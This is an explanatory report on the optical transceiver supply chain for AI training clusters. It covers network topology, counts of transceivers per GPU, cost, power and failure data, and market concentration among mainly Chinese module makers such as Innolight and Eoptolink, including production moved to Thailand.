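# Concentration in the Optical Networking Supply Chain and AI Training Clusters

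## How training clusters are wired and what an optical transceiver does

An optical transceiver is a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light to send down a fibre, and turns incoming light back into electrical signals. Every fibre link needs one at each end. Makers of optical components took in $7.7 billion from data centres in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.0 billion from telecoms, according to the market research firm Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). AI is the main reason data centres spend so much more. Companies train large AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and optical links join those GPUs into one machine. A few firms, most of them Chinese, assemble most of the transceivers, using lasers and chips made by a different small group of mostly American and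 Japanese firms.

### Why training needs a network

A large model does not fit on one GPU, and one GPU would take far too long to train it. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Training stores several numbers for each parameter, which together fill at least 102 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The computation requires many more GPUs than the storage does, because a model of this kind needs roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text. One H100 would need about 3,000 years to do this, and finishing in 60 days would take about 18,500 of them, close to the 16,000-plus that Meta reported using.

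Engineers split the work in several ways and usually combine them. Under data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups then pool their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Pipeline parallelism gives each group a few of the model's layers, and each group passes its output to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across GPUs, which must swap partial results many times in every step. Some models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and expert parallelism sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs.

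The GPUs work in lock-step. They compute, exchange results and wait for the exchange to finish, so each round lasts as long as its slowest transfer. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe how this affected one OpenAI training run on 50,000 GPUs. One transceiver on a switch glitched, and its four links dropped in and out for about a minute. Three of the servers on those links were working on the job. The whole job's throughput fell by about a quarter, then recovered.

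OpenAI and Microsoft designed that network to tolerate faults, and mostly it does. Links between switches fail constantly with almost no effect on training, because traffic takes other paths. The weak spot is the last link, between the GPU's network card and the first switch. If the transceiver on the card drops out, the job cannot tolerate the loss, though Araujo and colleagues call such events rare. A GPU whose link never comes up cannot join the job. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, Nvidia engineers Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) call the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to bring up quickly, because it has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and dust from the building site can spoil a connector.

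### Scale-up, scale-out and links between sites

The scale-up network connects the GPUs inside one server or rack so tightly that they work as a single computer. It carries the traffic that tolerates the least delay, especially tensor parallelism, and so far it is mostly copper. It is also by far the fastest network in the cluster. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU package, or 0.9 in each direction. The 800-gigabit network cards in the largest clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe carry 0.1 terabytes a second in each direction, a ninth as much.

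Those cards belong to the scale-out network, which joins servers and racks through switches. Its links are usually between a metre and about 2 km long, and sometimes reach 10 km across a campus. The boundary between scale-out and scale-up networks is not exact. Xu and colleagues note that the industry has not yet agreed on its terms, and a scale-up system can span several racks.

Some clusters also need links between sites, which the industry calls scale-across. One building can run out of power or floor space, and DIGITIMES's *AI基礎建設邁向Scale Across 相干光供應鏈需求快速升溫* (2026) describes how hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, spread a GPU cluster over buildings 2 to 40 km apart. These links use coherent transceivers, which encode data in the phase of the light as well as its strength and need more elaborate receivers. Meta began the first large deployments in early 2026,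 according to Cignal AI. Most of the argument over supply concerns the modules used inside a data centre, which are a separate product from coherent modules.

### Switch tiers

A switch takes in data on one port and forwards it out of another, and no switch has enough ports for a whole cluster. Araujo and colleagues show how to connect switches in tiers, using switches with a capacity of 51.2 terabits a second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second each. Each bottom-tier switch connects 32 network cards, one per GPU, to 32 switches above it. A pod has 32 of these bottom-tier switches and so 1,024 GPUs. A third tier joins 64 pods, for 65,536 GPUs in all.

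Every switch below the top layer has as much capacity going up as coming down, so any GPU can in principle reach any other at full speed. Engineers call such a network non-blocking and its layout a fat tree or Clos network. Khashab and colleagues describe Nvidia's designs as typically non-blocking. This appeals to operators because a job should run equally well on whichever GPUs are free.

Full bandwidth requires many links. In the three-tier design, data passing between distant GPUs crosses five switches and six links. OpenAI and Microsoft avoid the third tier by splitting each 800-gigabit card into slower ports, eight of 100 gigabits in one version, and building a separate parallel network for each port. The same switch then has 512 ports, so two tiers can connect up to 131,072 GPUs, with fewer links and therefore fewer transceivers than three tiers would need.

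### Why copper gives out

Over short distances, copper is cheaper than optics and uses less power, so engineers use it wherever it reaches. Its reach is short because cables absorb more of an electrical signal the faster it changes. Neighbouring wires also interfere with each other, and connectors reflect part of the signal back. The receiver can correct for this distortion and loss only up to a certain cable length, which gets shorter with each increase in speed.

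Ethernet links bundle several parallel streams, called lanes, and the newest lanes carry 200 gigabits a second. For these lanes, the IEEE P802.3dj Task Force's *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives* (2024) sets targets of at least 1 metre for copper cables, and of 500 metres and 2 km for fibre links. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives the reach of a plain copper cable as just under a metre. Powered chips in the cable can extend that to about three metres, but such cables typically draw more power than optical ones. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, also give about 1 metre, and conclude that plain copper confines a scale-up network to one rack. They work for Lightmatter, which develops optical replacements for copper and so has an incentive to stress copper's limits,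 but their figure is consistent with the IEEE target.

Using more lanes instead of faster ones helps only up to a point because, as Huang and colleagues observe, the front panel of a switch and the edge of a GPU package have limited room for connections. Copper can therefore still connect a server to a switch in the same rack, but links that leave the rack, which make up most of the scale-out network in a large cluster, have to be optical.

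### Inside an 800G module

*A Comprehensive Overview of High-Speed Optical Communications*, by chadw, compares the module at each end of these links to a matchbox in size. A common type is the 800G DR8, which Nvidia adopted in mid-2024 in place of a shorter-range design, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. It carries 800 gigabits a second in each direction, over eight lanes of 100 gigabits. Each lane uses one fibre to send and another to receive.

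Data leaves the switch chip as a voltage signal, which is distorted by the time it has crossed a few centimetres of circuit board to the transceiver module. A digital signal processor (DSP) recovers the data and sends it on as clean pulses, each at one of four voltage levels, so that each pulse carries two bits. A 100-gigabit lane needs about 50 billion pulses a second. An amplifier called the driver then raises the pulses to the voltage the modulator needs. A laser shines steadily into the modulator, and the voltage sets how much light passes through to the glass fibre, which carries the data as changes in brightness.

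Huang and colleagues put the loss from fibre and connectors at 4 to 6 decibels on links of 100 metres to 2 km, so between a quarter and two-fifths of the light arrives. ServeTheHome's *Going 800Gbps at up to 1000km with the Marvell COLORZ 800* explains that a photodetector turns this light into a faint electric current, which a transimpedance amplifier turns into a voltage large enough to measure. The DSP in the receiving module then works out which of the four levels the pulse had and passes the bits on to the switch or network card. Extra bits in the stream let the receiving end correct most errors. The IEEE objectives allow at most one wrong bit in ten trillion, or about one every twelve seconds at 800 gigabits a second.

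Each module sends and receives at the same time. A lecture from Texas A&M University describes the usual layout, in which a DSP handles both directions and the driver and receiving amplifier are separate chips. Some designs leave out the DSP to save power, but the remaining parts must then distort the signal very little.

### Two ways to make the light

Module makers can combine the laser and modulator in two ways, which require different parts. The first uses an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which puts both on one chip of indium phosphide (InP), a semiconductor that, unlike silicon, emits light well. Each lane needs its own EML, so an 800G DR8 module needs eight, according to the module seller FiberMall.

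Silicon photonics separates the laser from the modulator. A continuous-wave (CW) laser supplies steady light, and a silicon chip divides that light among several modulators. FiberMall describes an 800G design in which two lasers feed all eight lanes. Such a module needs a quarter as many laser chips as one with a laser for each lane, and its modulators are made with processes compatible with those for ordinary computer chips. But the lasers are still made of indium phosphide, and each must be brighter because it feeds four lanes instead of one.

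The industry is nevertheless moving towards silicon photonics. Cignal AI found that nearly all the 1.6T modules on the market in early 2026 used it. Its *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* adds that some vendors are now also switching from EMLs to silicon photonics for FR modules, which reach about 2 km.

### Module generations

A module's name gives its total speed in each direction. Manufacturers raise that speed by adding lanes or by making each lane faster, and in recent generations they have mostly made the lanes faster.

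| Module | Typical lanes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400G | 4 × 100G | Common in general cloud data centres |
| 800G | 8 × 100G, or 4 × 200G | The main product for AI clusters |
| 1.6T | 8 × 200G | Shipping in volume and rising |
| 3.2T | 8 × 400G | Lane technology demonstrated; no volume yet as a plug-in |

800G modules quickly overtook 400G. Manufacturers shipped over 42 million modules of 400G and above in 2025, split between 400G and 800G, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). They shipped almost 20 million more in the first quarter of 2026, when 800G made up the majority. In June 2026, Cignal AI expected 1.6T shipments to pass 10 million for the year.

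Later reports are consistent with this. In September, Tu (2026) called 800G mainstream in AI clusters and described a decisive move towards 1.6T in *Foxconn subsidiary broadens AI interconnect role as 1.6T enters deployment*. In October, 每日经济新闻's *新易盛：三季度产量环比增长 高速率产品放量提速* (2026) reported that the Chinese module maker Eoptolink had told investors that 800G is the mainstay of its deliveries this year and that 1.6T is ramping up. Its larger rival Innolight shipped more of both in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026).

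The parts for 3.2T modules exist, but the modules have no mass market. The chip designer Marvell has demonstrated the 400-gigabit lanes they require, Converge Digest reports. Cisco and Nvidia have a design on paper for a plug-in format with sixteen such lanes, or 6.4T, according to Telecompaper's *Cisco, Nvidia debut ultra-dense pluggable optics with 400 Gbps electrical lanes*. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* reports that Huawei planned live deployments of a 3.2T module for late 2026. That module sits on the board close to the processor, a step towards the co-packaged optics that may one day replace plug-in modules.

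### The stages of supply

A finished module depends on a long chain of companies. *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (李, 2026) describes much of this chain. Refiners produce indium, which specialist firms turn into indium phosphide crystals and slice into wafers. Laser makers build EMLs and CW lasers on the wafers and cut them into chips. Chip designers supply the DSPs, drivers and amplifiers. Module makers align the lasers with the fibres, assemble the parts and test the result. The modules go into equipment from switch and server makers, and the final buyers are mostly cloud companies. Few firms cover more than one or two stages, and neighbouring stages are often in different countries.

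## How many transceivers a training cluster needs

A large training cluster needs roughly two to six optical transceivers per GPU, depending on how its operator lays out the scale-out network. For 100,000 GPUs, that is between 200,000 and 600,000 transceivers.

### Deriving the count

In a non-blocking tree of switches connecting N GPUs with one network port each, the first layer consists of N links from the GPUs' network cards to the bottom-tier switches. Because the tree is non-blocking, each higher layer also has N links of the same speed, so a network with L layers of links has N × L links. Each link has two ends, so there are 2NL optical port-ends, or 2N(L − 1) if the first layer is copper.

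The number of switch tiers, L, depends on the size of the cluster and on how many ports each switch has. L tiers of k-port switches can connect at most 2 × (k/2)^L GPUs, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A 51.2-terabit-per-second switch has 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. Two tiers of these switches can connect 8,192 GPUs and three can connect about 524,000, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs three.

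A three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs has 600,000 port-ends. Of these, 100,000 are on network cards, and each takes a 400G module. The other 500,000 are on switches, where one 800G module can serve two 400G ports. The cluster therefore needs 250,000 of the 800G modules and 350,000 modules in total, or 3.5 per GPU. Other network designs for the same number of GPUs give quite different totals.

| Network for 100,000 GPUs | Port-ends | Modules on cards | Modules on switches | Modules per GPU |
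|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, 400G ports | 600,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 250,000 (800G) | 3.5 |
| Two layers | 400,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 150,000 (800G) | 2.5 |
| Three layers, the first copper | 400,000 | none | 200,000 (800G) | 2.0 |
| Three layers, upper two with a third of the bandwidth | 333,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 117,000 (800G) | 2.2 |
| Three layers, 800G ports, 1.6T modules on switches | 600,000 | 100,000 (800G) | 250,000 (1.6T) | 3.5 |
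| Three layers, 800G ports, 800G modules on switches | 600,000 | 100,000 (800G) | 500,000 (800G) | 6.0 |

Removing a layer saves a third of the port-ends. Araujo and colleagues give the same saving for OpenAI and Microsoft's two-tier network.

Using copper in the first layer saves even more modules, but only works if the first switch is very close to the server. Many AI clusters have a rail-optimised layout, in which the GPUs in one server connect to different switches. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on tolerating network faults, notes that this layout requires fibre between the cards and the switches.

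The fourth row of the table shows oversubscription, which gives the upper layers less bandwidth than the GPUs can send. *RailX* (2025), which proposes a cheaper network for training, gives a smaller example with two tiers of 64-port switches. A non-blocking tree connects 2,048 chips, while one with 3:1 oversubscription connects 3,072 at a lower cost but with only a third of the bandwidth between distant chips.

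Doubling the port speed doesn't change the number of modules if the modules double in speed too. If the switches keep 800G modules, each port needs its own module and the total rises to 600,000. Faster ports can also force the operator to add a tier of switches. With 800G ports, three tiers of 51.2-terabit switches can connect at most 65,536 GPUs. To connect 100,000, the operator would need a fourth tier (and 800,000 port-ends), a switch with more ports, or some way of splitting the ports as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

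### Published designs

*Cisco Nexus Hyperfabric Cloud RA with NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reference design that Cisco updated in August 2026, matches the formula exactly. Its largest version connects 73,728 GPUs through three tiers, with an 800-gigabit card for each GPU and 800G modules throughout. Cisco lists 73,728 modules on the servers, another 73,728 at the other end of those links, and 294,912 between switches, for a total of 442,368, or six per GPU. A two-tier version for 4,608 GPUs has 18,432 modules, or four per GPU. Cisco advises customers who expect to outgrow that size to build three tiers from the start, so some relatively small clusters will also have six modules per GPU.

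Nvidia's design for 4,608 GPUs uses fewer modules because each switch module serves two ports. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists 4,608 modules on the servers, 4,608 between switches and 2,034 on the switch ports that face the servers. The last number is probably a typo for 2,304, half the number on the servers. With that correction, the total is 2.5 modules per GPU, as in the two-layer row of the table.

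The cloud company Lambda gives a figure for a larger cluster. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* puts the requirement at roughly 655,000 modules across the switching fabric for 128,000 GPUs, or about five per GPU. This fits a three-layer network if Lambda counted the modules on switches and left out those on network cards. (Engineers often write 131,072 as 128K, and five times 131,072 is 655,360.)

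All these figures cover only the compute network, which carries traffic between GPUs. A cluster also needs a front-end network for storage, management and outside users. Cisco's full parts list for 36,864 GPUs includes about 48,000 optical modules outside the compute network, at speeds from 100G to 800G. They bring the total to 7.3 per GPU.

### Share of world shipments

Even a very large cluster uses a small part of world output. The 350,000 modules in the worked example are less than 1% of the more than 42 million modules of 400G and above that manufacturers shipped in 2025, and under 2% of the almost 20 million they shipped in the first quarter of 2026. At six modules per GPU, that quarter's shipments could connect about 3.3 million GPUs if none went to other uses. Pressure on supply therefore comes from many companies building clusters at once, while general cloud data centres keep buying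 some of the same modules.

Quarterly shipments of these modules first exceeded 10 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Cignal AI (2026), and were nearly twice as high two quarters later. Cignal AI also raised its forecast for 2026 shipments of 1.6T modules twice, from more than 5 million in January to almost 10 million in April and more than 10 million in June.

Estimates of the market's value differ partly because firms count different things. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) values transceivers for AI at $16.5 billion in 2025 and forecasts $26 billion for 2026. Cignal AI counts all optical components for data centres, a broader category that had already reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter, so TrendForce's forecast may be too low.

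### Cost and power

Transceivers make up around 9% of the cost of a large cluster. Patel and colleagues estimate that networking accounts for 15% of the cost of a cluster of Nvidia GB300 GPUs with a three-layer network, and that transceivers account for 60% of the networking cost. They assume that the buyer pays Nvidia's relatively high prices for modules, so the share could be lower for a buyer who gets them elsewhere. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025) reports a claim, heard many times in the industry, that transceivers account for most of a large cluster's cost. Patel and colleagues' estimates suggest that they account for most of the networking cost only.

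Prices per module are harder to establish. *Opus* (2026), which proposes replacing a cluster's electrical switches with optical ones, assumes $879 for an 800G module. Patel and colleagues assume $1,000 for a generic 1.6T module, which carries twice as much. Large buyers probably pay less than $879 for an 800G module. Dividing all data-centre optical revenue in the first quarter of 2026 by the number of 400G-and-above modules shipped gives an average of roughly $400, which is an overestimate because some of that revenue came from other products. The average includes cheaper 400G modules, but most of the modules were 800G. Six modules per GPU would cost about $5,300 at the price in *Opus* and $2,400 at the $400 average.

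Transceivers account for a smaller share of a cluster's power than of its budget. Patel and colleagues put the power draw of an 800G module at 16 to 17 watts. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs on a three-layer network would draw 435 megawatts, with transceivers using 17 megawatts, or about 4%. That power could instead run nearly 8,000 more GPUs and their share of the other equipment.

Nvidia has given a higher figure for the transceivers' share of power. *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports the company's claim that an AI data centre can use up to 2.4 million transceivers and 24 megawatts to run them, which can be more than 10% of its total power. These numbers are hard to reconcile. At six modules per GPU, 2.4 million modules would serve 400,000 GPUs. A cluster of that size would draw about 870 megawatts at Patel and colleagues'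 rate, and 24 megawatts is less than 3% of that. Nvidia also had a reason to stress how much power the modules use, because it was launching switches that do away with most plug-in modules. The 4% estimate seems more reliable.

### Failures and spares

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. It attributes 35 of them (8.4%) to network switches and cables, and far more to faults in the GPUs themselves.

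Other operators have since attributed a similar or higher share of failures to the network. *SHIFT* cites data from Alibaba, which attributed 15.8% of all training failures to the network, with 9.1% from network cards and 6.7% from optics. In its clusters that use InfiniBand, the main alternative to Ethernet, Microsoft's Azure attributed 8.3% of failures to the network. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) covers ten months of 2025 in one GPU cluster, where link failures were the largest category. That category combines optical modules with network cards, so there is no separate figure for optics. Technicians could often fix a link by unplugging the module and plugging it back in, or by resetting the card's software.

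These shares do not measure how often any one link fails, and estimates of that rate differ widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation for 100,000 GPUs that assumes each link between a card and a switch lasts five years on average. The first failure would then come in less than half an hour, and about 55 links would fail every day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, where 0.057% of such links failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have about two failures a day.

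Links also flap, meaning they drop out briefly and recover. Khashab and colleagues simulated ten flaps a minute in a cluster of about 64,000 nodes, a rate they took from the worst periods in real clusters. When they simulated flaps on the links to the servers in a cluster four times as large, the slowest exchanges between GPUs took 53% longer if the network needed 100 milliseconds to react and 260% longer if it needed 300 milliseconds.

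Operators can reduce the damage by giving each GPU more than one path into the network. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes a design with two separate sets of switches, called planes, in which a job continues at half the bandwidth after a single transceiver fails. If one module on the network card carries both planes, as in Cisco's design, the second plane does not help when that module fails. Failing links between switches do much less damage, and Araujo and colleagues leave them in service and give their repair a low priority.

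Replacements probably add little to the demand for modules. If links in all three layers of the worked example failed at Alibaba's rate, and each failure used up one module, the operator would need about 2,050 replacements a year, or 0.6% of the 350,000 installed. If links lasted five years on average, the number would be 60,000, or 17%. The lower estimate is more credible because it is based on measured failures, and it may be too high, since some links work again once a technician reseats the module. Newer and faster modules might fail more often than those Alibaba measured, but the failure rate would have to rise many times over before replacements became a large part of demand.

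### What GPUs can do without transceivers

GPUs without transceivers cannot join a training run that spans many racks, but they can do other work. In a GB300 rack, copper joins 72 GPUs into one scale-up system without any transceivers. That is enough for inference (running a finished model for users) with many large models. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 102 H100s for training, but the finished model's parameters take up only about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on 11 H100s.

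Inference still requires a front-end network to bring in users' requests. In Cisco's design for 36,864 GPUs, the equipment outside the compute network needs about 1.3 modules per GPU, out of 7.3 for the whole cluster. Some inference would suffer without the compute network. Lambda argues that AI agents, which make many model calls for one request, send more traffic between GPUs than earlier uses did.

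An operator with most, but not all, of the modules can still train models. Cisco's 73,728-GPU design has 32 groups of 2,304 GPUs, connected to each other only by the top layer of links, which uses a third of the modules. Without that layer, the operator would have 32 separate clusters, each with full internal bandwidth. Each would be useful for experiments and for training smaller models, but too slow for the largest runs. The Llama training run that would take 60 days on 18,500 H100s would take about 16 months on 2,304.

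Alternatively, the operator could build only one of the design's two planes. All 73,728 GPUs could then work on the same job with half the bandwidth, and the network would need 3.5 modules per GPU instead of six. Training would slow down, though not necessarily by half, because GPUs do much of their communication while they compute. When a card in OpenAI's network lost one of its four ports, Araujo and colleagues found that the job could slow by much less than the share of bandwidth lost. They did not test a permanent loss of half the bandwidth, which would be more serious.

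A shortage of transceivers would therefore mostly delay or slow the largest training runs. The companies planning those runs have a strong reason to pay whatever modules cost. If transceivers are 9% of a cluster's cost, doubling their price adds only 9% to the total, much less than the companies would lose by using the GPUs for work they were not bought for. Buyers with less at stake, such as operators of general cloud data centres, would probably run short first.

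## How concentrated the market is, by firm, country and place of manufacture

Chinese companies sell about 60% of the world's data-centre optics by value, and nearly three-quarters of modules at 800G and above. The largest of them, Innolight, has between a fifth and two-fifths of the market, depending on how analysts define the market. Concentration can be measured by the company that sells a module, the country where that company has its headquarters, or the country where the module is made, and for transceivers the results differ.

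### Why the published shares differ

Analysts roughly agree on how much Innolight sells. Zhitongcaijing's *From A-share Stars to “A+H” Dual Platforms* (2026), which summarises the company's prospectus, gives its 2025 revenue as 38.2 billion yuan, or about $5.3 billion. Cignal AI puts its data-centre revenue that year at more than $5 billion. Published estimates of its market share differ mostly because analysts divide its revenue by different market totals.

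The consultancy CIC, whose figures Innolight uses, puts the 2025 market for optical interconnects, including those for telecoms, at $24.8 billion, which gives Innolight a 21% share. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) counts only transceivers for data centres and estimates Innolight's share at 27%. Frost & Sullivan's *Industry Overview*, part of a smaller Chinese module maker's draft prospectus, covers all transceivers and also lists the faster ones separately. Its tables replace company names with letters, but the descriptions and revenues of the top three fit Innolight, its Chinese rival Eoptolink and the American firm Coherent.

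| What counts as the market | Period | Innolight's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical interconnects, including telecoms | 2025 | 21% | CIC, in Zhitongcaijing |
| All transceivers | 2025 | 23% | Frost & Sullivan |
| Data-centre transceivers | 2025 | 27% | Counterpoint Research |
| High-speed data-centre interconnects | 2025 | 28% | CIC, in Zhitongcaijing |
| Transceivers of 400G and above | 2025 | 29% | Frost & Sullivan |
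| Data-centre optical components | First quarter of 2026 | 34% | Cignal AI |
| Transceivers of 800G and above | 2025 | 39% | Frost & Sullivan |

Counterpoint's estimate of Innolight's share, 27%, is lower than Cignal AI's 34% mostly because it is an average for 2025, while Cignal AI's is for the first quarter of 2026. By Cignal AI's count, Innolight had 25% a year earlier. Its revenue nearly tripled over that year, from 6.7 billion to 19.5 billion yuan, while the whole market slightly more than doubled.

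Estimates of the Chinese share are closer together. Cignal AI and Counterpoint Research both put it at about 60% of revenue. The Manila Times' *From optical modules to chips* (2026) cites the research firm LightCounting for a share above 60%, with Chinese companies in seven of the top ten places. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56%. Counterpoint estimates that Chinese firms have a higher share of units, nearly two-thirds, which implies that they earn about a fifth to a quarter less per module than other firms. Lower prices for comparable modules could explain the difference, as could a larger proportion of slow, cheap modules.

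Sources agree less about second place. Counterpoint ranks Coherent second, with 17%, and Eoptolink third, while Cignal AI and Frost & Sullivan rank Eoptolink second and Coherent third. According to Frost & Sullivan, modules of 400G and above brought in about 45% of Coherent's module revenue in 2025 and 82% of Eoptolink's, so any count that gives more weight to AI clusters will favour Eoptolink. By the first quarter of 2026, Eoptolink was also far behind Innolight, at $1.1 billion to Innolight's $2.6 billion.

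Some modules also carry the name of a company that did not make them. Nvidia relies heavily on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, and a module that Innolight builds can be sold under Cisco's label. Market share measured by brand would include that sale in Cisco's total. Market share measured by manufacturer is more useful to a buyer worried about supply.

### Concentration by firm and by country

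Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% of a market adds four times as much to the index as four firms with 10% each. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the agencies call those between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for highly concentrated markets at 2,500.

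Frost & Sullivan's 2025 market shares are detailed enough to calculate the index at three speed levels. The scores in the table are minimums because they exclude unranked suppliers.

| 2025 revenue | All modules | 400G and above | 800G and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | 23.1% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Eoptolink | 15.3% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Coherent | 12.7% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| All ranked Chinese firms | 57.4% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
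| All ranked American firms | 15.5% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Nationality unknown | 27.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Index by firm | 1,020 | 1,310 | 2,070 |
| Index by headquarters country | 3,500 | 4,000 | 5,400 |

By firm, the overall market is only just moderately concentrated. The market for modules of 800G and above, which AI clusters mainly use, is highly concentrated by the 2023 standard and moderately concentrated by the 2010 one. Innolight contributes 1,521 of the 2,070 points in the 800G-and-above market.

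The unranked suppliers are a weakness in these figures. Together they hold 17.7% of the market for 800G and above. If the ranking is complete, each is smaller than the last ranked firm, which has 0.5%, so there must be at least 36 of them. It seems more likely that the ranking omits a few larger suppliers, but this makes little difference to the result. If four equal firms shared the remainder at each level, the index would be about 1,200 for all modules, 1,490 for 400G and above, and 2,150 for 800G and above, and every market would stay in the same category.

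More recent data suggest that concentration is rising. Innolight and Eoptolink had 34% and 14% of Cignal AI's broader market in the first quarter of 2026, which already gives about 1,360 before counting anyone else. Innolight's nine-point gain added roughly 530 points in a year. (The 2023 guidelines regard an increase of more than 100 points from a merger as significant in a highly concentrated market.)

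Evidence on 1.6T modules alone is thin. The Manila Times puts Innolight's 2025 share at between 50% and 70%, but the article promotes China's role in AI supply chains and gives no source for the estimate. Its figure for 800G, over 40%, is close to Frost & Sullivan's, which gives the article some credibility. Even a 50% share of 1.6T would put the index above 2,500. Very few companies were shipping 1.6T modules in volume in 2025, and Innolight's share could easily fall as more begin to.

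The index by country treats all firms from one country as a single firm. It is far above 1,800 at every speed, even assuming that the suppliers of unknown nationality are spread over many countries. If those suppliers were all Chinese, the index for 800G and above would be about 8,350.

Antitrust agencies would not normally add up firms' shares by country, because Innolight and Eoptolink are separate companies that compete for the same orders. The country index is useful for assessing risks that affect all the Chinese firms at once, such as an export restriction from Beijing or an import ban from Washington. Splitting orders between Innolight and Eoptolink protects a buyer well against a factory fire or a bad batch, but hardly at all against restrictions by either government. The transceiver market as a whole is moderately concentrated by firm and highly concentrated by country, so it can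 have healthy price competition and still be politically fragile. For the newest modules, a serious problem at Innolight alone would also leave a large gap in supply.

### Chinese modules made in Thailand

Both indices assign a company's sales to its headquarters, but many modules from Chinese companies never pass through a Chinese factory. InnoLight has production bases in Suzhou, Tongling, Chengdu, Taiwan and Thailand, according to Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Eoptolink has also built high-volume lines in Thailand. Counterpoint Research reports that the final assembly, optical alignment and testing of modules for American customers often take place in South-East Asia, and attributes this to fear of tariffs and trade restrictions. InnoLight (2020) already listed factories in Taiwan and Thailand, so the move is not entirely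 new.

Smaller firms have done something similar. One module maker has its headquarters and main research centre in Wuhan, another research centre in Shanghai, and a factory for high-speed modules in Penang, Malaysia, according to *Business*, a chapter of its draft Hong Kong prospectus.

Innolight's overseas business has its own company and brand, TeraHop, which handles research and sales for foreign markets, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). Innolight owns 67.7% of TeraHop and outside investors own the rest, FilingReader (2025) reports. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module is Chinese if it contains an American DSP and American optics and is assembled in Malaysia.

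An Innolight module assembled in Malaysia or Thailand is Chinese by ownership, since the parent company is Chinese, holds a controlling stake and is subject to Chinese law. Its design and content are of mixed origin. Innolight designs its modules, with research offices in China, the United States and Singapore, but buys the most valuable parts from other companies. Zhongji InnoLight estimates that optical and electrical chips make up more than half the material cost of a mainstream high-speed module, and the suppliers of the fastest chips are mainly outside China. Innolight's production costs were 54% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so chips may account for around a quarter of what a customer pays. Gross profit was the largest single portion, at 46% of revenue.

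Whether a factory's owner or its location matters more depends on the risk. If a war, an epidemic or a customs rule stopped goods leaving China, a Chinese company's factory in Thailand could keep working until it ran out of parts. That might not take long, because packaging, substrates and passive components come largely from China, according to Cignal AI. If a government acted against the company, the factory's location would offer no protection. Ownership is therefore the best single test of political exposure, and counts by headquarters are a reasonable guide to it. But those counts overstate how much production would stop if only the factories in China shut down.

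Factories abroad also reduce geographic concentration only partly. If Innolight and Eoptolink moved all their production of 800G and faster modules to Thailand, and every other ranked firm produced in its home country, Thailand would make 60% of the world's supply. The index by place of manufacture would then be about 3,850, which is lower than the 5,400 by headquarters but still more than twice the threshold for high concentration. Actual production is less concentrated in Thailand, because both firms keep factories in China and Chinese makers are also building in Indonesia. Coherent, an American company, also does some of its manufacturing in China.

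### How the industry moved to China

The Chinese lead in fast modules is recent. Frost & Sullivan gives each firm's 2025 revenue and its annual growth since 2023, which is enough to calculate the 2023 shares.

| Share of revenue | All modules, 2023 | All modules, 2025 | 800G and above, 2023 | 800G and above, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | 12% | 23% | 28% | 39% |
| Eoptolink | 4% | 15% | 5% | 21% |
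| Coherent | 16% | 13% | 16% | 8% |

By these figures, Coherent was the world's largest module maker in 2023. Its sales of 800G and faster modules grew by two and a half times over the next two years, but its share halved. The eight Chinese firms in the ranking increased their combined share of all module revenue from about 30% to 57%. CIC's figures put Innolight first every year since 2021, but CIC defines the market differently. By either measure, the AI boom greatly widened the Chinese lead.

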